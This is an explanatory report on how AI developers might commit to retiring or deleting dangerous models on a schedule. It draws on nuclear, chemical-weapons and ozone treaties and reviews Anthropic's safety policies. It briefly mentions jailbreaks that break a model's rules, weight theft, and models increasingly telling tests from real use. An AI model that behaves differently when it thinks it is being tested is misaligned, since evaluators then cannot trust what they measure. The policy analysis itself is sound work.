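# Time-limited commitments by AI developers to retire or restrict dangerous models

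## What does it mean to promise to retire a model while still running it?

A transition commitment is an AI developer's promise, made while a dangerous model is still in use, to restrict, retire or delete it by set dates. The idea comes from arms control. Some disarmament treaties, such as the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, let a state join while it still has its weapons and then require it to destroy them on a schedule. An AI developer in a similar position would have a model that earns money, customers who depend on it, and evidence that it could help someone do serious harm. The developer would keep running the model under limits for a while, but would have to remove it by a fixed date.

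### What a model consists of

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights and the software to run them make up a working model. Running the model to produce an output, such as an answer in a chat window, is called inference.

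Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

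Copies of a model's weights start to accumulate during training, when developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to run published models, explains that developers do this because a run may be interrupted and because staff can compare the output at each save with what they expected. Barnett points out that a large training run also spreads many instances of the weights across different machines. To answer millions of requests, the developer then loads the same weights onto machines in many places, which *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes as a mix of rented chips, shared data centres and widely scattered sites. Some copies therefore sit in buildings the developer does not own. A checkpoint from late in training may also be nearly as capable as the finished product, so a promise that covers only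 the finished product may leave a similarly capable model in the developer's hands.

Transition commitments assume that the developer has kept the model's weights private. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer tighten filters, cut off users or shut the whole system down.

### From restriction to deletion

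The mildest step is to restrict the model by limiting its users, uses or abilities while keeping it running. According to *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a developer can block suspect users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of prompts per hour, filter dangerous outputs, stop customers from training the model further, or forbid high-stakes applications. Anthropic already restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons in its Claude Fable 5 model, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Such restrictions deal with users who simply type a dangerous question, but are less effective against determined ones. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes how certain patterns of dialogue could "jailbreak" a model, or get it to break its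 own rules. The model also usually keeps the underlying ability, because common training methods steer it away from harmful answers without removing that ability.

Next, the developer can stop public access, which prevents strangers from jailbreaking the model. The company's staff and automated systems can still use it, and outsiders see little of that use. This matters most for a model that is good at AI research, because the company could withdraw it from sale and still use it to build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic evidently regards internal use as a separate risk. In November 2026 it announced a 14-day wait before it lets a newly trained model work on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

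A developer fully retires a model only when it stops internal use as well, so that nobody runs the model. Companies use the word more loosely. At Anthropic, "retirement" normally means that the public loses access while the company keeps the weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Full retirement ends misuse by employees and any misbehaviour by the model itself. But the weights are still on working servers, where staff could quickly restart the model and an intruder could steal it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

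Storing the weights offline addresses most of that worry. The developer moves a copy to media with no network connection, locks it away and wipes the working copies. A remote thief can then no longer reach the weights, but an insider with the right keys still can. So can the company, which may change its mind when a rival pulls ahead or a new owner arrives. Bringing the model back would be cheap because inference needs few chips.

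Deletion, the last step, destroys every copy the developer holds or controls. The developer can then get the model back only by training it again, which it may well know how to do. Deletion does not affect copies that have already leaked. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer cannot shut down what other people build from leaked weights. Deletion also leaves intact any smaller models that someone has trained to imitate the original's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Verifying that weights have been deleted is also an unsolved problem, according to Barnett.

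### An invented case

Suppose a developer earns $5 million a day from one model. The developer sells access through a chat service and an API, keeps the weights private, rents data centres in several countries, and uses the model in its own research. Some months after release, testers establish that the model gives serious help with biological weapons.

By the standard in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a model provides "serious help" if someone without deep expertise, using it as an adviser, would have a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months.

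The late discovery is realistic. Tests before release miss things, and outsiders later find new ways to extend a model, for example by giving it tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The biological risk is also realistic. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its older models could not give real help with dangerous biological research, but that its newer ones could handle far more complex work and needed tighter rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The invented case is simpler than the 2025 episodes in one respect, because its developer has a firm finding, while those companies had doubts.

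The company loses nearly all of the $5 million a day at the second step, when public access stops. Ending internal use, moving the weights offline and deleting them reduce revenue little further, though the company also loses a research tool and the option of releasing the model again. Disputes over timing will therefore mostly be about when customers lose access. Continued sales would bring in $150 million over thirty days and $450 million over ninety.

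### The four parts of the promise

A transition commitment for this developer would need a trigger, interim limits, a deadline and some means of enforcement.

The trigger is the event or finding that starts the time limit, here the testers' result. Someone has to define it beforehand, or the company can always decide that it hasn't happened yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one company that would consider removing or deleting a model "as a last resort", but found no precise account of what would lead it to do so.

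Interim limits govern the model between the trigger and the deadline. The developer might block all advanced biology, serve only customers whose identity it has checked, and make no new copies. The deadline sets what the developer must have done by which day, such as ending public access by day 90. Enforcement means that someone outside the company can check compliance and make a breach cost more than it earns. On day 89 the developer will still be making $5 million a day and will have reasons to ask for another month. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional promises, did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

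An immediate ban leaves no interim in which a developer keeps running a model it has promised to retire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that government should be able to block the deployment of models that present unacceptable risks, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. That power is easiest to use before release, when no customer relies on the model. Using it against a model already in wide use means switching the service off immediately.

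A pause on training concerns models that do not exist yet. When Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, existing customers lost nothing and no existing model became safer. A pause is also meant to end. Anthropic had written earlier in the year that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. A transition commitment must specify the trigger and the adjudicator, but not what lifts it, because it ends with the model's retirement.

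Routine product retirement looks most like a transition commitment because it has a date. Anthropic guarantees sixty days' notice before a model stops accepting requests, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 less than a year after release, according to *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists nine retirement dates between the end of November 2026 and the start of April 2027, covering more than twenty models from three companies. Developers can therefore withdraw widely used models on a timetable, but they do so for their own reasons, chiefly the cost of keeping old models running, and they can move the dates. They also usually have a newer model ready for customers. In the invented case, moving customers to a newer model may not reduce the danger, since that model may well be better at biology too.

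### Dispose first, or sign first

A developer could shut the model down and delete it before binding itself never to bring it back, or it could sign first and then dispose of the model on a schedule. Disposing first makes the promise cleaner, because nothing dangerous runs while the promise is in force and any use of the model is a breach. But the developer then gives up the whole $5 million a day before anyone else is bound to anything.

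A developer might accept only the second order in large part because of its customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can break the applications people have built on a model and send them to competitors, and that in some industries it could cause serious economic harm or cost lives. OpenAI faced a milder reaction in August 2025, when it abruptly withdrew its GPT-4o model. Users protested and the company quickly brought it back, explaining later that some had needed more time to move their work. OpenAI later set a retirement date of 13 February 2026 and kept to it. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes these events and the lawsuits that, while the model was still available, blamed it for several deaths. The second withdrawal is weak evidence that schedules help, because by then only 0.1 percent of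 users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. But the first does show that a company can reverse an abrupt withdrawal when users object.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called even a six-week training delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that must switch off its main product before signing could permanently lose its customers to rivals in that time. It would also have a reason not to look for problems if one bad test result could immediately end its income.

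The main objection to signing first is that a promise to stop later lets the developer keep running the model now. For ninety days, the developer in the invented case would knowingly sell a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, and one successful jailbreak or theft in that time could be enough for someone to do so. Under Karnofsky's own example of a commitment, a developer that cannot put adequate safeguards in place should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Delay may also make stopping harder. Barnett argues that restraint requires a greater sacrifice as society comes to depend on AI, and customers who spend the ninety days building new products on the model would add to that sacrifice. A defender of the schedule can reply that the realistic alternative is a developer that refuses to sign and keeps running the model with no end date. That reply works only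 if the developer would have refused to stop at once, and its own word is weak evidence of that, because any developer earning $5 million a day would say the same.

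## How have treaties let states join before destroying their weapons?

Article 4 of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons lets a state with nuclear weapons join either before or after destroying them. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans its members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's assessment of how far states comply with the ban, names the first route "join-and-destroy" and the second "destroy-and-join".

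No nuclear-armed state has taken either route, so Article 4's detailed design is untested. Evidence on how such schedules work in practice must come from other cases, especially the destruction of the world's chemical weapons.

### Article 4, step by step

Under the destroy-and-join route, a state eliminates its whole nuclear weapons programme before the treaty takes effect for it. The route covers any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day negotiators adopted the treaty. Once it is a member, the state must help an international authority confirm that the programme is gone. It must also agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Talks on those inspections must start within 180 days and the agreement must take effect within 18 months, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center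 for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

A state can ratify the treaty while it still has nuclear weapons. The treaty takes effect for that state 90 days later, and the state must then "immediately" take its weapons off operational status. Within 30 days of that date, it must declare its weapons to the UN Secretary-General. Within 60 days, it must submit a "legally binding, time-bound plan" for eliminating them and for closing or irreversibly converting every related facility. An international authority negotiates the plan with the state and submits it to the next meeting of the treaty's members for approval. The state then reports its progress at every meeting. By the time it completes the plan, it must have begun negotiating IAEA inspections. Once those are in force, it makes a final declaration that it has met its commitments.

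The exception for armed members covers only the ban on possession. A join-and-destroy state may therefore keep its warheads for years, but from the first day it may not use them, threaten to use them or hand them to anyone else. A literal copy of Article 4 would give the developer in the invented case less time than it wants. The developer would have to end both public access and internal use on the first day, and would have time only for disposing of the weights.

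Approval of the plan could take a while. The members next meet in late November 2028, according to Jiji Press's *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* (2026), a Japanese news report. If a state ratified on 1 January 2027, its plan would be due around the end of May and could then wait eighteen months for a vote, unless a third of the members asked for an extraordinary meeting. The most urgent step, standing the weapons down, sensibly does not depend on that vote.

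The weakest part of the design is the authority that would negotiate the plan and verify the result. Article 4 requires members to designate this authority but does not name it. In 2022 the members decided they did not have to choose one yet and set up a working group, led by Mexico and New Zealand, to study the matter. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor expected the members to need many years to agree on a method of verification. In late 2026 they were still stressing the need to advance one, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. If a nuclear-armed state joined before the members had designated an authority, the Secretary-General would have to call a special meeting.

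Any member may also withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article 17, which covers withdrawal, has no separate rule for a member that is partway through destroying its weapons. Withdrawal becomes less useful to a state as it destroys more of its warheads.

### Where the ten years came from

The treaty's drafters left the time limit for destroying weapons to the first meeting of members, which set it at ten years on 22 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022). A state can ask the other members for up to five more years, but only because of unexpected difficulties. It has to explain those difficulties, submit a revised plan and ask for no more time than it needs. The decision doesn't include a start date, but the members presumably meant the ten years to run from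 the day the treaty takes effect for that state.

Kütt and Mian (2019) proposed a ten-year deadline in *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction*. They started from the rate at which states had dismantled warheads in the past. States built more than 125,000 warheads between 1945 and 2013 and had about 17,200 left by the end, so they had dismantled roughly 100,000 in seventy years, or more than 1,400 a year. At that pace, the 13,890 warheads that existed in 2019 would be gone in about a decade.

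The two researchers then checked individual countries. The United States had 6,185 warheads in early 2019 and would have to dismantle about 620 a year. It dismantled more than 1,500 a year in the early 1990s. Russia would need to dismantle about 650 a year, and its two remaining plants could perhaps handle 1,000. A separate estimate was based on the number of work shifts needed to dismantle each type of American warhead. If crews worked on nine warheads at once, one shift a day and five days a week, they would finish in just under nine years. They would need twenty years if they worked on only four at once.

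These figures assume that states make dismantlement a priority, which they haven't done lately. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor and the Federation of American Scientists estimated that in 2022 the United States dismantled 184 warheads and Russia about 100. At 184 a year, the United States would need more than thirty years to dismantle its 2019 stockpile. Kütt and Mian argue that a state joining the ban would have to stop building and refurbishing warheads, which would free the same plants and workers to dismantle them. That seems right for the United States, whose plants handled nearly 750 warheads a year between 1999 and 2017, counting maintenance and assembly as well as dismantlement.

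They also argued for a possible extension, because most nuclear-armed states have only one or two dismantling plants and a single accident could close one for a long time. They suggested up to ten more years, and the members allowed up to five.

A schedule also needs a definition of "destroyed", which the treaty lacks. The United States considers that a warhead no longer exists once workers separate its fissile core from the explosives around it. By 2014 it had more than 14,000 such cores in storage, and a state with that many could rebuild weapons quickly. Kütt and Mian would count a warhead as destroyed only when workers have also deformed or chemically altered its main parts, so that reusing them would take substantial further work. For example, a press could flatten the cores inside a sealed metal bag. The American definition resembles a developer's claim to have retired a model whose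 weights it still stores.

Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) gave states that have no nuclear weapons of their own but host another country's 90 days to have them removed. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor had suggested up to three years, in *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW*. But Kütt (2022), in *Deadlines for nuclear-armed states and nuclear hosting states*, told the members' meeting that past American and Soviet withdrawals from Cuba, East Germany, Taiwan, Hungary, South Korea and Greece each took less than 90 days once the governments had decided. Kütt also saw no need for extensions, since the five present hosts already send weapons home regularly for maintenance.

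Both deadlines are based on records of how long the physical work takes. A developer can wipe a disk in hours, so a deadline for retiring a model would have to be based on something else, such as how long hospitals or software companies need to switch to another product. Outsiders would find that time harder to measure, and the developer would know more about it than anyone else.

### Chemical weapons

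The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is the main real-world test of letting states join before destroying their weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles after joining, including the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest. The convention immediately banned them from using the weapons and gave them ten years to destroy their stockpiles.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* divides the ten years it allows for destruction into stages, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A member had to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous weapons within three years of the convention taking effect, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and the rest within ten. To destroy even 1 percent, a state had to build a working destruction plant. Years before most of the stockpile was due to be destroyed, the early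 deadlines therefore tested whether a government had spent the money and obtained the permits.

To measure what percentage of its weapons a member had destroyed, inspectors needed to know how much it had to begin with. The inspection rules, which FAS reproduces as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, required each member to declare the total quantity of every chemical and the coordinates of every storage site, along with a detailed inventory of each site and a diagram marking its bunkers. OPCW inspectors compared the declarations with what they found. While a destruction plant was running, they watched the work on site and monitored it with their own instruments.

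Russia did not destroy the first 1 percent of its chemical weapons until 2003, three years late, and the United States reached 45 percent in 2007, also about three years late. The other members granted both countries extensions, eventually to April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed, but both missed that deadline too. Russia had started late and was short of money. In the United States, people living near the storage sites opposed incinerators, Congress required other methods at the sites in Colorado and Kentucky, and federal law prevented the army from moving the weapons to plants in other states.

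The convention had no procedure for members that missed the final deadline, so in December 2011 the members created one by 101 votes to 1, with Iran voting against. Late states would continue destroying their weapons, name a completion date, report regularly and admit visitors from other member governments. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finally committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, according to HDIAC, a US defence information centre. It destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, twelve weeks before that date but eleven years after the convention's final deadline. The OPCW (2023) reported that inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons from all the declaring states.

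The eleven-year overrun did limited harm because the weapons sat unused in guarded bunkers and inspectors had already counted them. Retiring a model late while customers still use it would be much worse, because the danger comes from use. The delay would also be lucrative, since at $5 million a day the developer in the invented case would take in about $20 billion over eleven years.

The American and Russian governments also had little use for the weapons they were destroying. HDIAC calls the US stockpile obsolete, and Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of it, twelve years before the convention took effect. The record is therefore good evidence that inspections and stages can keep a willing but slow government destroying its weapons, but much weaker evidence that they could make an unwilling one give up something valuable.

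We also learn little from it about hidden weapons. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, describes every country except four non-members as free of its "verified" arsenal, and that qualifier is important. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Inspectors had confirmed that the declared stock was gone, but they could not tell whether Syria had declared everything.

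### South Africa disarmed first

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It had six complete devices when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in early 1990. South Africa wanted to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires every other member to have no nuclear weapons. It could not join while armed, so it took the devices apart first and joined in July 1991.

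South Africa did not disclose its nuclear weapons until March 1993. By then, IAEA inspectors had been checking the country's nuclear material for more than a year without official confirmation that some of it had come from bombs. After de Klerk's announcement, they had to establish how many devices had existed and whether all the weapons-grade uranium was accounted for. South Africa had destroyed the design documents, but production records helped. UNIDIR's *Examining Modalities for Nuclear Disarmament in the ME WMDFZ Treaty* (2023), a UN institute's study of disarmament routes for the Middle East, reproduces a graph of the enrichment plant's daily output. From such records, inspectors can estimate how much weapons-grade uranium a plant could have made and compare the total with what the state hands over. The IAEA reported later in 1993 that it had found no sign of anything missing.

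Conditions were favourable because the arsenal was small, the uranium could be measured, and the government wanted to end its international isolation and let inspectors visit whatever they asked to see. The same approach in AI would mean using training logs and storage records to reconstruct which models and checkpoints a developer once had, after the developer says they are gone. Model weights are also much easier to copy than uranium.

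South Africa ratified the nuclear ban treaty in 2019 and led the consultations behind its ten-year deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. The ban is stricter on states that disarm before joining than the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in 1991. They must declare their former arsenal within 30 days and submit to a check of how they destroyed it, so they could not stay silent for almost two years, as South Africa did after joining the earlier treaty.

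### A phase-out for products still on sale

The Montreal Protocol is closer to the commercial problem, because companies were profiting from CFCs when governments agreed in 1987 to cut them back. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were damaging the ozone layer. Under the original schedule, production and consumption would freeze at 1986 levels, then fall to 80% of those levels, and then to 50% before the end of the 1990s. Producers could still sell CFCs legally at every stage, but in shrinking quantities.

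In 1990 the members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to January 1996 for richer countries. The scientific evidence had become more alarming, and the chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell. Developing countries had until 2010, with cuts of 50 percent by 2005 and 85 percent by 2007, and a common fund helped them pay for new equipment. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a country could not take over the market by staying out.

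Some uses had no substitute by 1996. Under a 1992 decision, a government could ask for an exemption if a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative was feasible. An expert panel reviewed each request, and the members approved a quantity for particular years. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers. Patients kept their medicine while manufacturers developed new propellants, and the exemptions shrank until they ended in the 2010s. A transition commitment could use the same process for, say, a hospital system that would fail without the model, but it would also have to keep the hospital's access from spreading to other users.

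Exemptions tend to be larger when the test for granting them is looser. Governments could seek exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also covers, by arguing that losing it would cause a "significant market disruption". In 2005, the year richer countries were supposed to stop using it, the protocol's members let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount. The exempted amount took over a decade to fall close to zero.

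Compliance with the CFC dates was good, but Russia and several other former Soviet countries missed the 1996 date. The members gave them new timetables, foreign donors paid for much of the conversion, and Russia closed its production in 2000. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising when they should have been falling, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. This was possible because the gas escapes into the air, where any laboratory can measure it. Copies of a model's weights can't be detected this way.

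### The case against the nuclear ban, and the reply

Critics of the nuclear ban can first point out that no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The treaty's first review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 members by then, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Japan and the members of NATO did not attend even as observers, Jiji Press reported. Delegates adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The most concrete result was a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help, but a trust fund for them was delayed. The conference had no armed member whose progress under Article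 4 it could review.

Some nuclear-armed states and NATO also describe the treaty as a call for "unilateral" and "unverifiable" disarmament, which the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor calls misleading. Article 4 lets a state disarm alone, as many of these critics want North Korea to do, but rivals could also agree to join and disarm together. The ban treaty requires verification of disarmament, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not.

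The reply is correct about the text of the treaty, but it does not give the United States or Russia a reason to disarm first. Article 4 gives each state its own schedule, regardless of what its rivals do. The answer on verification is also incomplete while the members have no authority to carry it out. A more hopeful view, from a 2022 UN study quoted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, is that a state that had chosen to give up nuclear weapons would want to prove it and would allow inspections. South Africa eventually did this, but Syria, which joined a disarmament treaty under threat of American air strikes, did not.

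Critics can add that deadlines slip, as they did for chemical weapons. Supporters can answer that those stockpiles are now gone, and that the missed deadlines gave other governments repeated chances to demand explanations and new plans. Supporters have the stronger argument on chemical weapons, but it is less convincing for a danger that continues every day until the schedule ends.

### Why the successful schedules worked

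The most important condition was probably that the owners could manage without what they were giving up, which no treaty schedule could ensure. Generals no longer wanted the chemical weapons, South Africa's government had come to see its bombs as a liability, and chemical companies had replacements for CFCs. Where owners lacked a good replacement, as farmers did for methyl bromide, exemptions multiplied. A developer with a safer model ready for its customers would be in the chemical companies' position, but one whose dangerous model is also its only competitive product would be closer to the nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

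Delays in destroying chemical weapons were tolerable because the weapons stayed in their bunkers from the first day, so inspectors and governments could argue about incinerators for years. The Montreal Protocol allowed continued use of ozone-depleting substances, but its members relied on steep and frequent cuts in quantity. A commitment that allows full use until the last day includes neither an early end to use nor gradual cuts.

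The schedules also relied on a verified inventory. Inspectors could confirm that the United States had destroyed 45 percent of its stockpile because it had declared the total, site by site, and they had checked it. Without such an inventory, there is no reliable total from which to calculate a percentage, and a state can meet the timetable by destroying only what it chose to declare. Because the schedules included early targets, other governments could see that Russia and the United States were falling behind years before the final date.

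Extensions worked best when someone other than the late party approved them and set conditions. The United States got more time on the condition that it commit to a specific date, report regularly and accept visits, and it met that date. The inhaler exemptions worked similarly. Each covered a particular use for particular years and lapsed unless the members renewed it, so the manufacturer had to show each time that patients still had no alternative.

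## What have AI developers promised and done so far?

The clearest written promise to withdraw or delete a dangerous AI model is in section 6.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). This safety framework, which set out the safeguards required for different model capabilities, took effect on 14 May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that contains no such promise.

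### Anthropic's promise of 2025

Anthropic set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, and specified the safeguards required at each one. A model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most thieves, though not from a state that targeted Anthropic specifically. The company tested models already in use as well as new ones. If it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

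Section 6.2 covered what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections before the company had them ready. It would first look for interim measures that were quicker to set up but gave the same assurance. It might block certain answers, hand questions on one subject to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. It might also move the weights to an isolated network to guard against theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would approve the measures and share their plan with the board.

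If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk of misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the original model back once the protections were ready. If security was inadequate, it would delete the weights. Anthropic would also stop training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

The developer in the invented case would have begun by filtering biology questions. If its chief executive judged the filters good enough, it could have kept selling the model with no end date. Otherwise it would have had to withdraw the model, but section 6.2 set no deadline beyond requiring Anthropic to act "promptly". The section also gave nobody outside the company power to enforce the promise. Anthropic expected to need the stronger steps rarely, and it appears never to have announced a withdrawal or deletion under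 section 6.2.

Anthropic did set time limits for testing, but it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month limit, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the limit to six months, arguing that rushed tests were of lower quality. The three-day delay did no harm, and its reason for the longer limit is plausible. But Anthropic granted its own extension, whereas the United States and Russia needed other governments to approve extra time for destroying their chemical weapons.

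### Why Anthropic gave it up

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the great difficulty of achieving future safeguards alone.

Anthropic gives biology as an example of this ambiguity. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was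 low. More than nine months later, he writes, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for AI research. Two weeks before the new policy, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic then replaced the threshold in February, clarified the new one in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, AI tools that made research much faster would not cross the threshold unless the overall pace of AI progress also doubled. Models would also cross it if they could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

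This is a serious problem for a transition commitment, which needs a trigger. A developer could start the transition period when it can no longer show that a model is safe, or wait until someone shows that the model is dangerous. Anthropic used the first rule in 2025, which was practical because the consequence was better filters and security. If the consequence had been retirement within ninety days, the company would have had to retire its best model on evidence that was still inconclusive nine months later. It would probably have had to retire each of that model's successors too. Under the second rule, the transition period might not start until the model was obsolete. Dangerous models may therefore be more common in practice than firm findings of danger like the one in the invented case.

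Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company had also come to think that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could be left to set the pace.

Karnofsky argued more broadly against binding promises. AI changes quickly, so a company may commit to something that later becomes very burdensome and does little for safety. Its staff may then try to satisfy the wording and neglect the purpose. Williams and Freund describe a related incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have brought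 very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A retirement date would strengthen that incentive, because the company would lose its product by making the declaration.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments and that dropping them made the company harder to trust in future. The piece quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound Anthropic. Karnofsky replied that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had included an exception for cases where rivals did not adopt similar safeguards. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

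The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz thought it better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they are right, the 2025 promise to withdraw or delete a model was weak even while it was in force. A similar new promise from Anthropic would deserve less trust than the first one did.

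The old policy did change what Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on dangerous biology and chemistry. But employees who met the policy's standard were helping the company release its models. Retiring a model offers them no such reward, so success with jailbreak filters is only modest evidence that a company would keep a commitment to retire one.

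### What is left in the later policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not require the company to withdraw or delete a model in use. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to delay development and deployment in certain competitive situations, and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others. A delay in deployment could conceivably include taking a model off sale, but Anthropic does not say so.

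Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must cover every public model and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. Anthropic could therefore report that a model posed a high risk, keep selling it and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the reaction that breaking a promise to pause would have.

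Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though most of the later changes were small. If the policy had contained a retirement date, outsiders might have had no warning before the company removed it.

### Other developers' frameworks

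Many developers wrote their frameworks after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitment not to deploy might cover models already in use, but the companies agreed on no procedure or date for withdrawing one. The only firm deadline they set was to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but it took six and faced no formal penalty.

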